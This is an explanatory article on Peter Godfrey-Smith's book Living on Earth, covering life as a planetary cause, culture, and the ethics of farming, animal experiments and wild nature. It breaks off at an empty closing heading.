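# Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Living on Earth" (2024): life, agency and value

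## What does the book claim about living things as causes, and how was it received?

*Living on Earth* is a 2024 book by the Australian philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith about how living things have changed the planet and how humans should use the power they now have over other animals and wild nature. Godfrey-Smith teaches history and philosophy of science at the University of Sydney, and many of his examples come from his scuba diving. The book completes a trilogy on the evolution of mind, following *Other Minds* (2016), which focused mainly on octopuses, and *Metazoa* (2020), which covered most of the animal kingdom. Farrar, Straus and Giroux published the American edition in September 2024 with the subtitle *Forests, Corals, Consciousness, and the Making of the World*. William Collins had published the British edition a month earlier with the subtitle *Life, Consciousness and the Making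 of the Natural World*. Godfrey-Smith (2024) explains in *Living On Earth, Online Notes* that the main title recalls David Attenborough's 1979 television series *Life on Earth*.

The nine chapters are "Shark Bay", "Earth Enlivened", "The Forest", "Orpheus", "Human Being", "Consciousness", "Other Lives", "Wild Nature" and "Seamount". They cover, roughly in order, the history of life, the human mind, and then ethics and death.

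Godfrey-Smith now uses "consciousness" to mean the presence of any kind of feeling, so a squid is conscious if it feels like something to be a squid. The formula comes from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", which Godfrey-Smith credits. In Writer's Voice's *Interview Transcript*, a conversation about the book, he says he used to resist using the word so broadly but gave up because the whole discussion had moved that way. He thinks consciousness in this sense is probably common among animals. He considers the case for octopuses and for crustaceans such as crabs pretty good now, and thinks insects are fairly likely to have it too. Plants, which have signalling systems but no nerves, probably do not.

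In the book, agency is the power of living things to change their surroundings by what they do. An organism can have it without feeling anything. Agency covers much more than deliberate choice, a form of it that evolved late.

### From mind as product to mind as cause

The first two books treated the mind as a product of evolution. Godfrey-Smith told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the third began as a complement to them, about what minds do once they exist. He regards mind as one aspect of living activity, so he widened the subject to what living activity in general causes, with thought and consciousness as an especially effective variety. He calls the book a history of "organisms as causes, rather than evolutionary products", a line Richard Schiffman quoted in Undark's *Book Review*.

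The shift owes a good deal to Richard Lewontin, a Harvard geneticist who for decades criticised accounts of evolution that treat organisms only as solutions to problems set by the environment. Organisms also change the environments that go on to select them. Godfrey-Smith refers readers to an essay by Lewontin in *The Dialectical Biologist* (1985), which Lewontin wrote with Richard Levins. Biologists have since given the idea technical names. "Niche construction" is the subject of a 2003 book by John Odling-Smee, Kevin Lala and Marcus Feldman, and an "ecosystem engineer" is a species, such as an earthworm, that alters a habitat for the others in it. These ideas are compatible with natural selection. Burrowing worms are still products of selection, but they also change the soil in which they and their neighbours will evolve.

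Godfrey-Smith now describes much of the book as a "history of choice", a phrase that came up in another conversation about it. He laid out the stages of this history in Nautilus' *Motion Made Minds* (2024). Bacteria direct their activities and, in a sense that must be used carefully, make choices. Nervous systems then make choice finer and eventually mental. Later, some animals go beyond repeating what has worked out of habit and begin to plan. They can represent the consequences of something they have never done and do it because those consequences look good. The latest stage is human deliberation, in which people talk over what to do.

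Organisms acted before they could choose their actions. Godfrey-Smith sorts action into five broad kinds, including feeding, altering the environment and gathering information, and he suspects that all five are very old. Even some single-celled organisms build things. He is unsure only whether single cells ever act mainly to gather information. He doesn't list tool use separately because he treats it as a way of pursuing some other goal.

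### Oxygen

Photosynthesis, the first major case of life as a cause, involves no minds. Sunlight by itself does little chemistry on a dead planet. Godfrey-Smith quotes a comparison by Minik Rosing and colleagues in which a mole of photons of blue light, the most energetic visible light, carries 298 kilojoules, while breaking the bond between hydrogen and oxygen in a mole of water takes 492. One photon has far too little energy to break the bond, so light striking bare rock and sea just turns to heat. Chlorophyll overcomes this by absorbing several photons in succession and pooling their energy.

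The earliest photosynthetic organisms did not release oxygen. Avi Flamholz explains in an article that photosynthesis needs a supply of electrons, which these organisms took from elements such as iron, sulfur and manganese, all much less abundant than water. The ancestors of cyanobacteria, microbes that still live in almost every body of water, combined two photosynthetic machines that could each work alone. Together, the two could take electrons from water, leaving oxygen gas. Knoll (2008), in *Cyanobacteria and Earth History*, dates this change to at least 2.32 to 2.45 billion years ago, and possibly much earlier. Godfrey-Smith's date of around 3 billion years ago falls in the earlier period, which is still disputed.

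Oxygen reacts with many substances, so as it built up in the air, in the episode many geologists call the Great Oxygenation, new kinds of minerals formed and the cycles of other elements changed. Much later, oxygen made animal life possible, with its muscles, nerves and brains. But with 80,000 Hours, Godfrey-Smith dwelt most on the use of water as a raw material for photosynthesis. Because water is nearly everywhere, photosynthesis could now go on wherever there was water and light, and the planet could hold vastly more life, which meant more evolution and more novelty. He suggested that a planet without this chemistry might have a little life in odd crevices, living on materials that are hard to use and never developing very far.

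Godfrey-Smith corrects the saying that rainforests are the lungs of the Earth by pointing out that today's forests rely on a stock of oxygen that earlier organisms produced. Scott Denning estimates that if photosynthesis stopped tomorrow, and most breathing stopped soon after for lack of food, the existing oxygen would last for millions of years. Jean-Pierre Gattuso and colleagues get a figure in the thousands, but only by assuming that organisms keep breathing, and Godfrey-Smith points out that they would run out of food before they ran out of oxygen.

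Godfrey-Smith told Nautilus that filling the atmosphere with oxygen brought the cyanobacteria no advantage and was a by-product. The book also tries to explain when purposive language is appropriate, drawing on the philosopher Larry Wright's view that a trait's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why the trait is there. By that test, getting electrons from water counts as a function, but changing the air does not. One of the largest things organisms have done to the planet is therefore agency only in the thinnest sense, an effect of living activity that nothing aimed at.

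Andrew Knoll, a Harvard biologist who works on early life, thinks that oxygen-producing photosynthesis was very hard to evolve, and he reports that it evolved only once, in the common ancestor of living cyanobacteria. Godfrey-Smith finds this convincing, and it has changed his view of how much of evolution is accidental. He used to agree with Stephen Jay Gould, who in *Wonderful Life* (1989) imagined replaying the tape of life from around the Cambrian period, some 540 million years ago, and expected a very different outcome. Godfrey-Smith now places the deep contingency much earlier, at the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, and expects that a replay from the Cambrian would produce animals similar in relevant ways to the ones we know.

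Andrew Barron, a biologist who studies insects, heard the argument when the book was nearly finished and rejected it as a kind of chauvinism, or "oxygenist" thinking. He said that there are probably many ways for a planet to fill up with life and that human imagination is a poor guide to them, though he did not propose a particular alternative chemistry. Godfrey-Smith reports the objection and admits that the book mostly reflects Knoll's picture. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, because oxygen-producing photosynthesis could have a single origin either because it is hard to evolve or because the first cyanobacteria spread so quickly that they left no room for organisms that might have evolved it later.

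### Roots and rivers

Cyanobacteria began living inside other cells, and that line led to green algae, which gave rise to land plants. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *Living on Earth* (2024), the book says that algae moved onto land about 450 million years ago and that forests with large root systems followed some 40 million years later.

A river running through bare ground has loose banks, so its water tends to spread into shallow, shifting channels. Roots hold the banks together and make the flow more directed. This changes how the river cuts and carries sediment, which over long periods alters valleys and even mountains. Godfrey-Smith cites geological work on the fossil record that apparently shows quite a dramatic change in the shape of rivers after plants evolved. Plants, along with fungi, are also largely responsible for soil. Slow causes like these are easy to underrate.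 The forest chapter begins with the young Charles Darwin in the Blue Mountains near Sydney, looking at huge valleys and finding it "preposterous" that the water now running there could have hollowed them out.

Plants also affect the air through the weathering of rock, which is slower than photosynthesis. Carbon dioxide dissolved in rain reacts with rock, and rivers carry the products to the sea, where the carbon ends up in new rock. Roots and the chemicals they release speed the weathering. The cycle works as a rough thermostat because rock weathers faster in a warmer climate, which draws more carbon dioxide out of the air and cools the climate. The basic mechanism would work without life, but life strengthens it.

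### Where the claim stops

Godfrey-Smith accepts that plants such as the opium poppy have spread enormously through their effects on human decisions, but he told Writer's Voice that it goes too far to say they choose or manipulate. The interviewer, Francesca, had mentioned the novelist Amitav Ghosh, who has come to think of the poppy as having created the opium trade, and Godfrey-Smith recalled Michael Pollan writing about food plants in a similar way. He said that anyone writing a history of choice should be careful not to see choice where it is absent or only metaphorical. He held this view "with some caution", and it fits a little uneasily with his willingness to say that bacteria choose in a sense. The difference may be that a bacterium directs its own movements, whereas the poppy's supposed strategy depends on decisions made by other creatures.

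In the 1970s, James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that life and its surroundings form a self-regulating system that keeps the planet habitable. The strong form of the hypothesis is that the Earth is itself a kind of organism. Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins objected early on that natural selection builds that sort of coordination only among things that vary and reproduce, and the Earth has no offspring. Godfrey-Smith has always thought the organism claim excessive. In the book he allows it as a metaphor, but says instead that the Earth "has been enlivened by its organisms".

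Tim Lenton, an Earth system scientist whose work informed the early chapters, does not let the sceptic off so lightly. Suppose the Earth is not an organism. Temperature, atmospheric oxygen and the saltiness of the sea have still stayed within ranges that suit life, when all of them could have wandered off, and somebody owes an explanation. Godfrey-Smith found this hard to answer. Part of his reply is luck. Lenton himself holds that asteroids brought much of the Earth's water, and no future usefulness to life could have summoned them, so even a friend of Gaia has to accept some good fortune. Having accepted some, perhaps we should get used to more. (Others think a fair amount of the water was here from the start, as Godfrey-Smith acknowledges, which would be luck as well.)

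He also doubts that every item on Lenton's list needs explaining, and salt is one example. Ordinary seawater is about 3.5 percent salt, and Lovelock once gave 6 percent as the limit for almost all organisms. But the water around the stromatolites (mounds built by cyanobacteria) at Shark Bay is about 6 percent salt, and Godfrey-Smith watched fish swimming in it. A few fish species survive above 12 percent. He also could not establish how steady the ocean's salt level has been over geological time.

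Lenton also has a positive proposal, which grew out of conversations with the evolutionary theorist William Hamilton, that the Earth might become stable by trial and error. If life upsets the conditions it depends on, the system crashes and restarts in a different arrangement, until one lasts. Godfrey-Smith objects that good trial and error keeps the helpful parts of each attempt. The organisms that survive a global freeze are the individually tough ones, whether or not they helped stabilize the whole, so each restart is closer to a new random draw. This seems the strongest part of his case, more persuasive than the appeal to luck, but it does not settle the question. Doolittle, the early critic, has since softened. In *Darwinizing Gaia* he still denies that Gaia reproduces, borrowing Godfrey-Smith's phrase "too many parents" to explain why, but he explores whether selection could work on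 persistence alone.

### Why technology arose on land, and in humans

Animals began in the sea, where they can drift, or sit still and filter food from the current, without drying out. Working on materials is harder. The 80,000 Hours host, Luisa Rodriguez, brought up an example from the book: it is difficult to hammer under water. Some marine animals do build or use tools. Small crustaceans called amphipods construct masts to perch on, and octopuses carry half coconut shells for protection. But Godfrey-Smith remarks that the list of seagoing tool users is short.

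His explanation turns on bodies. Technology of the human kind needs an animal that can manipulate objects, that can do things its species has not done before, and that has a centralised nervous system able to grow into a powerful brain. In the sea he finds no animal with the full set:

- Octopuses are superb manipulators and endlessly inventive, but control is spread through the body.
- Fish have the centralised nervous system and very little to work with. The jaw is useful, but there is only so much anyone can do with a jaw.
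- Arthropods, the group that includes crabs and insects, have appendages for every purpose. Each appendage has its own fixed job, like a blade on a Swiss army knife, which leaves small scope for novelty.
- Dolphins are intelligent, long-lived and social, and they learn by imitation. They are also stuck with what is more or less the body of a fish.

On land, mammals and birds combine a central nervous system, inherited from fish, with limbs that can be put to new uses, somewhat as an octopus's arms can. Land also allows the high temperatures needed for smelting metals and making alloys. Godfrey-Smith predicts that technologically capable aliens, if there are any, will descend from sea creatures that came ashore.

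The engineer Malcolm MacIver has argued that life on land also favoured brains that plan. Godfrey-Smith thinks he may be at least partly right, but notes that all the planning animals MacIver discusses are warm-blooded. Warm blood supports a more powerful brain and is easier to maintain on land, so it might explain some of the difference.

None of this distinguishes humans from other apes, or from crows. Godfrey-Smith explains the difference through culture, meaning the behaviours, skills and ideas that members of a community learn from one another. He largely follows the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). To show what culture can pass on, he reproduces at length Henrich's example of arrow-making in Tierra del Fuego, which took fourteen steps, seven tools and six materials. The maker started with a gnarled wood that needed a lot of straightening, polished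 the shaft with fox skin, and, if the archer was right-handed, used feathers only from the bird's left wing. No one could easily tell which of these details mattered, so a learner did better to copy the whole recipe than to try to improve it by reasoning.

Henrich thinks humans at some point crossed an irreversible threshold, when communities had accumulated more local knowledge than even a clever individual could rebuild in a lifetime. His best evidence is the record of European expeditions, especially in Australia, whose intelligent and well-equipped members died or turned back unless Indigenous people helped them. The explorers had their own culture, but it didn't suit the place, which supports Henrich's point that intelligence and equipment can't replace knowing what to eat there.

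Unlike a human child, a young octopus drifts off as a larva and never spends time with either parent, so each generation starts from its genes and its own short experience. Other animals do have some culture, including primates, dolphins, birds and even bees, which can learn from each other to pull a string for a reward. It is unclear why culture developed so much further in humans. Possible explanations include brainpower and, as the philosopher Kim Sterelny has suggested, a more cooperative way of life.

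### Reception

Reviewers generally preferred the natural history to the philosophy. Publishers Weekly called Godfrey-Smith an erudite and profound thinker but found the second half of the book hard to follow. Its reviewer thought his claim that minds are for guiding action was so broad that the discussion meandered, and judged that the book "doesn't quite fulfill its lofty ambitions". Schiffman, in Undark, called the book "difficult but rewarding". He found the abstract passages tedious and hard to follow in places, but thought the wealth of detail and the poetry of the writing made up for them.

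The most probing criticism came from Leon Vlieger, who blogs as the Inquisitive Biologist, in a review of *Living on Earth* (2024) for the bookseller NHBS. He preferred the first two books in the series. He thought the opening part dealt best with life as a cause, but he had expected more on how life and environment evolve together. The book discusses niche construction only briefly and leaves out epigenetics, the inheritance of changes in how genes work. He called the chapters on culture and consciousness "grab bags". He praised the discussion of Gaia as fair, and still thought the book worth reading.

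Kirkus Reviews (2024) was warmer, calling the book a thoughtful meditation with enlightening insights, but it recommended David Quammen's *The Tangled Tree* to readers who want a history of life. Papineau's essay in the Literary Review, *Homo Sapiens & Other Animals*, describes the trilogy as hard to classify because it mixes natural history, theoretical science and philosophy. The publisher quotes Becca Rothfeld in the Washington Post, who praised the book's "luscious and amazed language", and the Guardian, which praised its insights and some exquisite writing. Publishers choose such quotations to sell books, so these don't show whether either reviewer had complaints.

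## How should we treat the animals we farm and experiment on?

"Other Lives", the seventh chapter of *Living on Earth*, is about the animals whose lives humans control most completely, those on farms and in laboratories. Godfrey-Smith told Writer's Voice that the history of life does not directly determine what people should do now, though he hopes that knowing it will inform their choices. To say how people should treat these animals, he therefore needs to explain what an ethical claim is and where its authority comes from.

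### Ethics as something made

Philosophers disagree about whether people discover moral truths, as chemists discover facts about molecules, or make them. Godfrey-Smith places his view closer to the second position. He thinks an ethical claim is a kind of valuation, and that to value is to rank options, which may be actions, outcomes or ways of running a society. In his 2023 Harvard lecture *Boundaries of Consideration*, he treats valuation as a basic human activity, distinct from describing the world, giving a command or expressing an emotion.

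Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* (1998) influenced Godfrey-Smith, but he thinks Blackburn stays too close to expressivism, the view that someone who calls a practice wrong is expressing an emotional response or a preference. Their views don't differ much, and Godfrey-Smith is happy to borrow Blackburn's label "nondescriptive functionalism", which means roughly that ethical talk has a function in social life other than description.

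Godfrey-Smith uses history to explain why ethics can be made by people without being arbitrary. Norms began as ways of organising a community, often mixed up with theology and coercion. Once people could question norms in public, they had to defend them by explaining why they treated seemingly similar cases differently. New facts can make those differences harder to defend. Someone who would never keep a dog in a crate for life, but accepts this for pigs, has more to explain after learning how much pigs resemble dogs. Facts alone do not settle the argument, though, because people also have to decide which resemblances matter. In the lecture he says that we discover which animals are sentient, but decide where the boundaries of moral consideration lie.

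He takes a similar view of rights. He told Writer's Voice that they are political constructs, and very good ones, but that they do not exist in nature. Campaigners can usefully extend the idea to animals, for example by claiming a right for animals not to suffer as badly as they now do, but he prefers not to base his own argument on rights.

### Welfarism and its rivals

In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard builds on Immanuel Kant, hoping for an argument that would bind anyone who acts for reasons. When I pursue a goal, she argues, I take it to be good from everyone's point of view, so I expect others not to interfere without an important reason. To be consistent, I must then take the same attitude to the goals of others, including animals that pursue what is good for them.

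In *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures* (2021), Godfrey-Smith objects, against Korsgaard, that "good from everyone's point of view" has two meanings. It can mean that other people see that my goal makes sense for anyone in my situation, or that they have a reason to help me reach it. The first doesn't imply the second, or even that they have a reason to stay out of my way. He imagines taking someone's poorly guarded possessions while recognising that the owner has equally good reason to want to take his. Each sees the sense in what the other is doing, but this gives neither a reason to be considerate. Korsgaard could add further premises, as she did in earlier work, where she argued that what we value in ourselves is an animal nature that other creatures share. Godfrey-Smith doubts that ordinary choices commit us to any such view. His objection seems sound against the argument as he sets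 it out, but it means he must reach his own conclusions by what he calls a "less compulsory" path, which will not persuade someone who doesn't already care about animals.

His alternative is welfarism, which gives priority to how well each animal's life goes as the animal experiences it, especially when humans control that life. Like utilitarianism, it focuses on experience. But utilitarians add up the good and bad for everyone an action affects, so they can justify harming one animal if others benefit more. A welfarist considers each animal's good on its own. In this respect welfarism resembles Kantian views, but a Kantian who respects an animal's autonomy will object to humans running its life, whereas a welfarist can accept benign control if the life is peaceful and good.

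Godfrey-Smith admits that welfarism is not yet a full ethical theory, because it does not address conflicts between one creature's welfare and another's. This gap matters less on farms, where an alternative to the worst practices is usually available, than in medical research, where curing one creature may require making another suffer.

Godfrey-Smith bases his ethics on experience, even though his book is about agency. Korsgaard gives agency the leading role, as does Martha Nussbaum, who argues in *Justice for Animals* (2023) that thwarting an animal's significant striving is unjust. Both limit their concern to sentient creatures, but Godfrey-Smith doubts that agency alone justifies this limit. He cites a 2019 study in which evening primroses made their nectar sweeter within three minutes of being played a recording of a flying bee, probably to improve their chances of cross-pollination.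 He thinks the primrose is seeking a good of its own, though it probably feels nothing. Anyone who bases moral concern on agency therefore has to explain why the primrose is excluded, whereas a welfarist already limits concern to creatures that have experiences.

### The reincarnation test

In *Food and Farming* (2022), Godfrey-Smith argues that we should judge farming by the animal's whole life, not only by its slaughter, which is the focus of most criticism of meat. Farmers are responsible for that whole life because they bring the animal into existence, control how it lives and then kill it. Someone who catches a wild fish, by contrast, changes only when and how it dies.

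Godfrey-Smith distinguishes whole-life reasoning from the "replaceability argument", in which a farmer makes up for killing one animal by creating another. In whole-life reasoning, only the balance of good and bad in the animal's own life matters.

The minimum is a life worth living, one that is better for the animal than no life at all. Godfrey-Smith proposes the reincarnation test to judge whether a life meets this standard. You imagine that after you die you can choose between not coming back and coming back once as a given kind of animal, with no further lives to follow and no larger purpose to serve. He told 80,000 Hours that he would rather not come back than return as a factory-farmed pig or chicken, but would quite happily return as a cow on a humane farm. In the essay he also rejects the most intensive cattle farming and says he would not want to be a cow in a modern high-intensity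 dairy.

According to a US Department of Agriculture figure that Godfrey-Smith cites, about 73 million pigs were alive in the United States at any one time in 2022. In his 2024 notes, he also cites an estimate by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, that 99 percent of American farmed animals live on factory farms.

Godfrey-Smith concedes that the test is rough. If it is really you who returns, it is unclear what sort of mind you should imagine having in the pig's body. The answer also depends partly on how the person taking the test feels about being alive, a difficulty he does not raise in the essay. He gives his own liking for life as one reason for choosing the humane farm. Someone terrified of oblivion might accept even the factory-farmed pig's life, and someone weary of living might refuse the cow's, though neither attitude changes how well off the animals are. The test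 therefore works best at the extremes. Factory farming does seem to be an extreme, since he has yet to meet anyone who definitely wants to come back to it. He also accepts that he can't drop such thought experiments when they become inconvenient, as they do with wild animals.

### Two rounds of decision

Godfrey-Smith divides the choices about farming into two rounds. In the first, he concludes that humans are giving large numbers of animals lives not worth living and should stop. When the hosts of Philosophy Talk's *What's So Special About Humans?* (2024) imagined him as tsar of human-animal relations for a day, he said he would begin by ending factory farming, especially of pigs and chickens.

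He thinks wide agreement is possible here because people can reach the same answer from different starting points. Korsgaard, a Kantian, and Peter Singer, a utilitarian, both condemn factory farming. In the essay he compares this to John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different moral outlooks support the same political principles. Such agreement would justify changing the law as well as one's own diet. He doesn't expect producers to act first. Australian exporters ship live sheep to the Middle East in the northern summer, when many die of heat on board, and he calculates from a newspaper report that the trade earns at most an extra 20 dollars per animal.

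The second round of the debate is about whether farm animals should exist at all once the worst farming has ended. Abolitionists such as the legal scholar Gary Francione would end animal farming altogether, however kind the farmer. Godfrey-Smith disagrees with them but told Writer's Voice that he respects the position. He wants them to accept that it would leave very few farm animals alive. Advertisements for animal charities sometimes show pigs waiting for a kinder world, and he points out that such a world would contain very few pigs. Some abolitionists accept this because they think no farm animal's life can be made decent, and he calls their view coherent.

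Abolitionists often say that even the best farm exploits its animals, and they expect this to settle the argument. Godfrey-Smith replies that "exploitation", in its moral sense, comes from dealings between people of unequal power, and that we can choose whether to extend it to cows. He takes the charge as an invitation, which he may decline, to form a different relationship with animals.

Godfrey-Smith would choose to keep some humane farming, including slaughter, alongside some rewilding. He expects laboratory-grown meat to replace most other animal farming. He is somewhat uneasy about this view and says he hesitated each time he typed "we kill". He thinks standard dairy farming, which separates cows from their calves early and kills many of the males, is worse than the best meat production. When he wrote the essay, he counted butter and cheese as lapses, but not a steak from a farm he trusted.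 He disclosed that he owns a little stock in a dairy that keeps cows and calves together. He accepted sustainable wild-caught fish on the different ground that fishing cuts a wild life somewhat short, and he wondered whether he could hold both justifications at once.

In "If Not Vegan, Then What?", a 2023 essay for the magazine Aeon, Godfrey-Smith compared three options for people whose bodies don't do well on a vegan diet. He warned that there may be no common scale for ranking them, and ended by asking readers what they thought. *There Are No 'Ethical Alternatives' To A Plant-Based Diet*, published by Plant Based News, replied that "killing is killing", however humane the farm.

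### Can a good life justify the killing?

There is an argument behind that blunt reply. Godfrey-Smith agrees that a farmer who has given a cow five good years could still send her to a sanctuary on the morning of slaughter. He insists only that we can also judge the whole policy of raising and killing the cow, and that without the policy she would never have lived.

A human parallel that Godfrey-Smith does not discuss in the essay raises a problem for this defence. Nobody would excuse parents who had a child intending to kill it painlessly at twenty, even if the child had twenty wonderful years and would not otherwise have existed. So giving someone a good life does not in general entitle you to end it. Godfrey-Smith needs a relevant difference between the child and the cow, perhaps that the child has plans for the future, or that human society could not survive such a practice. Either might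 be enough, but the whole-life argument alone does not provide one.

Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) helped found the modern animal liberation movement, admits with some chagrin that he has no decisive refutation of the "conscientious omnivore", who eats meat only from animals that have lived well. In the passage from *Animal Liberation Now* (2023) that Godfrey-Smith quotes, Singer remains unsure whether it is good to create beings who will live happily, and whether this could justify killing them. He stops well short of endorsing the practice, suggesting that a simple rule against killing animals for food, except where health or survival requires it, may work out better in the long run. If existence cannot benefit the animal that comes to exist, a humane farmer cannot count a cow's existence as a benefit to her that offsets her death.

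The charge that we betray farmed animals affects Godfrey-Smith more than the charge that we exploit them. In the essay, he says that about ten thousand years ago humans and some animals entered something like a contract, in which the animals supplied food and received protection and a peaceful life. Factory farmers still take the food but no longer provide the protection. The charge may also apply to small farms, though he doesn't take it that far in the essay. A cow on a small farm learns to trust the people who feed her, and those people send her to slaughter. He could answer that she received what the contract promised her. But no animal ever agreed to the terms, so it is hard to say whether they included slaughter.

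Comparison with non-existence is also a low standard, because a life can contain a great deal of pain and boredom and still be slightly better than nothing. Godfrey-Smith recognizes this and treats a life worth living as necessary but not sufficient for acceptable farming. However, he leaves the further requirements to the second round, where he is relaxed about disagreement and less confident about enforcement. One objection, which he doesn't consider in the essay, is that this divides the two rounds in the wrong place. If pig producers improved conditions just enough for most people to choose the pig's life over oblivion, the strongest case for legal reform would no longer apply to them, even though millions of animals would still have poor lives. He could demand a clearly good life in the first round, but he might then lose some of the agreement that makes that round attractive.

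### Experiments

Some of the best evidence about animal minds has come from experiments that harmed animals. The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in the 1940s that rats carry an inner map of their surroundings. Later researchers put electrodes in rats' brains and found cells that fire when the animal is in a particular place. In 2015, Freyja Ólafsdóttir and colleagues reported that these cells can fire in sequences that represent paths through space the rat has not yet explored. Such work bears directly on the book's claim that some animals plan, but it requires rats to undergo surgery and live in a laboratory. Godfrey-Smith describes a 2023 talk by May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize for her part in the research. She stressed her laboratory's concern for its rats and suggested, based on videos of their behaviour, that they were not in a traumatic situation.

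Other cases are much worse. Godfrey-Smith keeps most of them out of the chapter and puts them in his notes:

- American laboratories used about 58,000 dogs in 2019, most of them beagles, which researchers favour because they are docile. Some force-feed the dogs harmful substances daily for months. A dog thirty inches long can legally live in a cage three feet square, and if the cage has twice that floor area the laboratory need never let the dog out for exercise.
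- To test antidepressants, researchers put mice and rats in a cylinder of water with no escape and time how long they swim before giving up.
- Margaret Livingstone's laboratory at Harvard sewed shut the eyelids of two baby macaques for their first year. It raised four others away from their mothers with almost no sight of a face, and the keepers wore welding masks.

In 2022 several hundred scientists called for Livingstone's work to end. American researchers used more than 70,000 nonhuman primates in 2018, probably mostly macaques.

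Defenders of animal research often cite insulin, the case that opens Kitcher's *Experimental Animals* (2015). In 1921 Frederick Banting and Charles Best removed a dog's pancreas and kept the animal alive for ten weeks with insulin. At least ten more dogs died in the work that followed. Before then, a child with type 1 diabetes was fortunate to live a year or so after diagnosis. By 1923, many such children could expect to live for decades. Korsgaard replies, according to *Fellow Creatures*, a review of her book in The Philosophers' Magazine, that research never saves human lives but at best extends them. That is true of all medicine, and extending a life by most of a lifetime is still a large benefit.

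Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, thinks insulin is a very special case. Most experiments offer no clear prospect of a particular cure, and nobody has systematically measured the benefits of each type of research. The gains from animal research as a whole may still be large. The biotechnologist Alex Telford, quoted in Asimov Press' *Raising Welfare for Lab Rodents*, writes that without mouse models we might never have had polio vaccines, organ transplants or gene therapies.

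Welfarism helps least here, because the dogs got nothing from insulin and a welfarist does not weigh their loss against the children's gain. Kitcher instead proposes a procedure in which a committee would discuss each planned experiment. People who know the species well would speak for the animals, others would speak for patients with the disease, and medical researchers would be a minority. He also warns against contrasting the laboratory with a peaceful nature that never existed, since natural selection brings suffering.

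Kitcher's second proposal is that laboratories could give their animals lives so good that, even with the experiments, they compare well with those of their wild relatives. Godfrey-Smith discussed it in Write On! Radio's *Peter Godfrey-Smith* (2024). He already uses this whole-life reasoning for farms and thinks he should apply it to laboratories too. The proposal fits welfarism because the same animal gets both the good and the bad. But if most wild mice die young and hungry, a laboratory mouse could have a better life than theirs and still have a bad one, so the test of a life worth living would be safer.

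In the interview, Godfrey-Smith says scientists should abandon, or at least massively reduce, very unpleasant experiments on sentient animals, especially mammals, that mainly serve curiosity. He takes seriously the possibility of continuing harmful work on mice and rats if their lives as a whole are good. He thinks harmful experiments on monkeys, dogs and cats should stop, but harmless studies of their behaviour, for instance in sanctuaries, can continue. He doesn't explain in the interview why a good enough life could not also justify harmful experiments on a dog. Perhaps he thinks laboratories could never provide such a life, or perhaps betrayal matters more when an animal has been bred to trust people. Applied without exceptions, his rule would also have stopped Banting and Best's 1921 insulin experiments on dogs, though he was talking about present-day research.

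Research animals still need somewhere to live after an experiment ends. In the chapter, Godfrey-Smith discusses the work of a few organisations, including Chimp Haven and Primates Incorporated, that have built retirement homes for former research primates.

### Where sentience gives out

Godfrey-Smith concentrates on mammals because he sees essentially no doubt that they feel pain. There is doubt about flies and worms, which many laboratories work on, and he expects that no line divides the animals that feel pain from those that don't. Researchers look for signs such as tending a wound, responding to painkillers or trading a harm against a benefit, and many of these signs come in faint and partial forms. Even flatworms, which have small and simple nervous systems, learn to avoid a place where something bad happened.

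For some time Godfrey-Smith suspected that insects might see and hear without being able to feel pain. Then in 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues, working in Lars Chittka's laboratory, offered bumblebees a choice between heated and unheated feeders. The bees avoided the heated feeders, but less so when these held much sweeter sugar water, which suggests that they were weighing discomfort against reward rather than just reacting by reflex. Godfrey-Smith doesn't regard this as decisive, and he would not extend it to all insects. Still, it casts doubt on the common view that we should look after cows but needn't worry about insects. Some people now recommend insects as a source of protein, and farming them would involve far more animals than farming pigs.

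## Should we protect wild nature or intervene in it?

Godfrey-Smith asked in conversation with Writer's Voice whether, if people close the farms and let the descendants of farm animals run wild, we should worry that the animals will suffer in ways we could have prevented. In the eighth chapter, "Wild Nature", he considers the same question for wild animals in general. Many starve, fall ill or are killed by predators, and in many species most of the young die soon after birth. Someone who judges a farm by how well each animal's life goes could judge a forest the same way, and conclude that people should change the forest or shrink it.

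Godfrey-Smith rejects this conclusion. He wants people to preserve some habitats and rewild others, which means restoring land or sea so that animals and plants can live there with little human control. He told 80,000 Hours that he found the topic hard and that the text reflects this.

Godfrey-Smith writes, in a line that Undark quotes, that human action "should not be contrasted with 'nature'". The chapter draws on a similar remark by Jackson Pollock. His wife, the painter Lee Krasner, said in a 1960s interview that when the teacher Hans Hofmann urged Pollock to work from nature, he answered that he *was* nature. On this view a car park is as natural as a forest, so Godfrey-Smith needs a reason other than naturalness to prefer the forest.

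### The case for intervening

The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues in "The Moral Problem of Predation" (2015) that people would have a reason to reduce predation if they could do so safely. He reasons that suffering is bad for an animal whatever causes it, so anyone who could prevent it without doing comparable harm has a reason to do so, and predators cause an enormous amount of suffering. People might reduce predation by letting some carnivorous species die out gradually, or by altering them genetically so that their descendants ate plants.

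McMahan's conclusion is conditional. He doesn't propose killing predators now, because with present knowledge, removing them would probably let their prey multiply until many starved. *Positive Duties to Wild Animals*, a Routledge collection introduced by Kyle Johannsen, also argues that we have significant duties to help wild animals, though its contributors disagree about the grounds of these duties and how to fulfil them.

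Martha Nussbaum also concludes that humans are responsible for wild animals, but for a different reason. In *Justice for Animals* and a 2022 essay, "A Peopled Wilderness", she argues that wild nature no longer exists, because human power now extends to every habitat. If she is right, nobody can simply leave wild animals alone, since deciding not to help them is also a way of managing them.

Godfrey-Smith writes that wild nature occupies a shrinking portion of the Earth, which implies that some is left. Part of his disagreement with Nussbaum may be over the difference between influence and control. Human-caused warming affects every desert, for example, but nobody decides where a desert parrot feeds. The difference matters because, under Godfrey-Smith's welfarism, people are responsible above all for the lives they control. If Nussbaum is right that humans control wild nature, the standard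 he applies to farms should apply to forests too. He concedes part of her point, having told 80,000 Hours that humans have ended up, "like it or not", with something like the role of a steward.

Nussbaum and Godfrey-Smith agree about safaris. She criticises tours that offer the sight of predators killing their prey, and he thinks a tourist who comes across a kill does well to look away.

### Pleasures, deaths and mistakes

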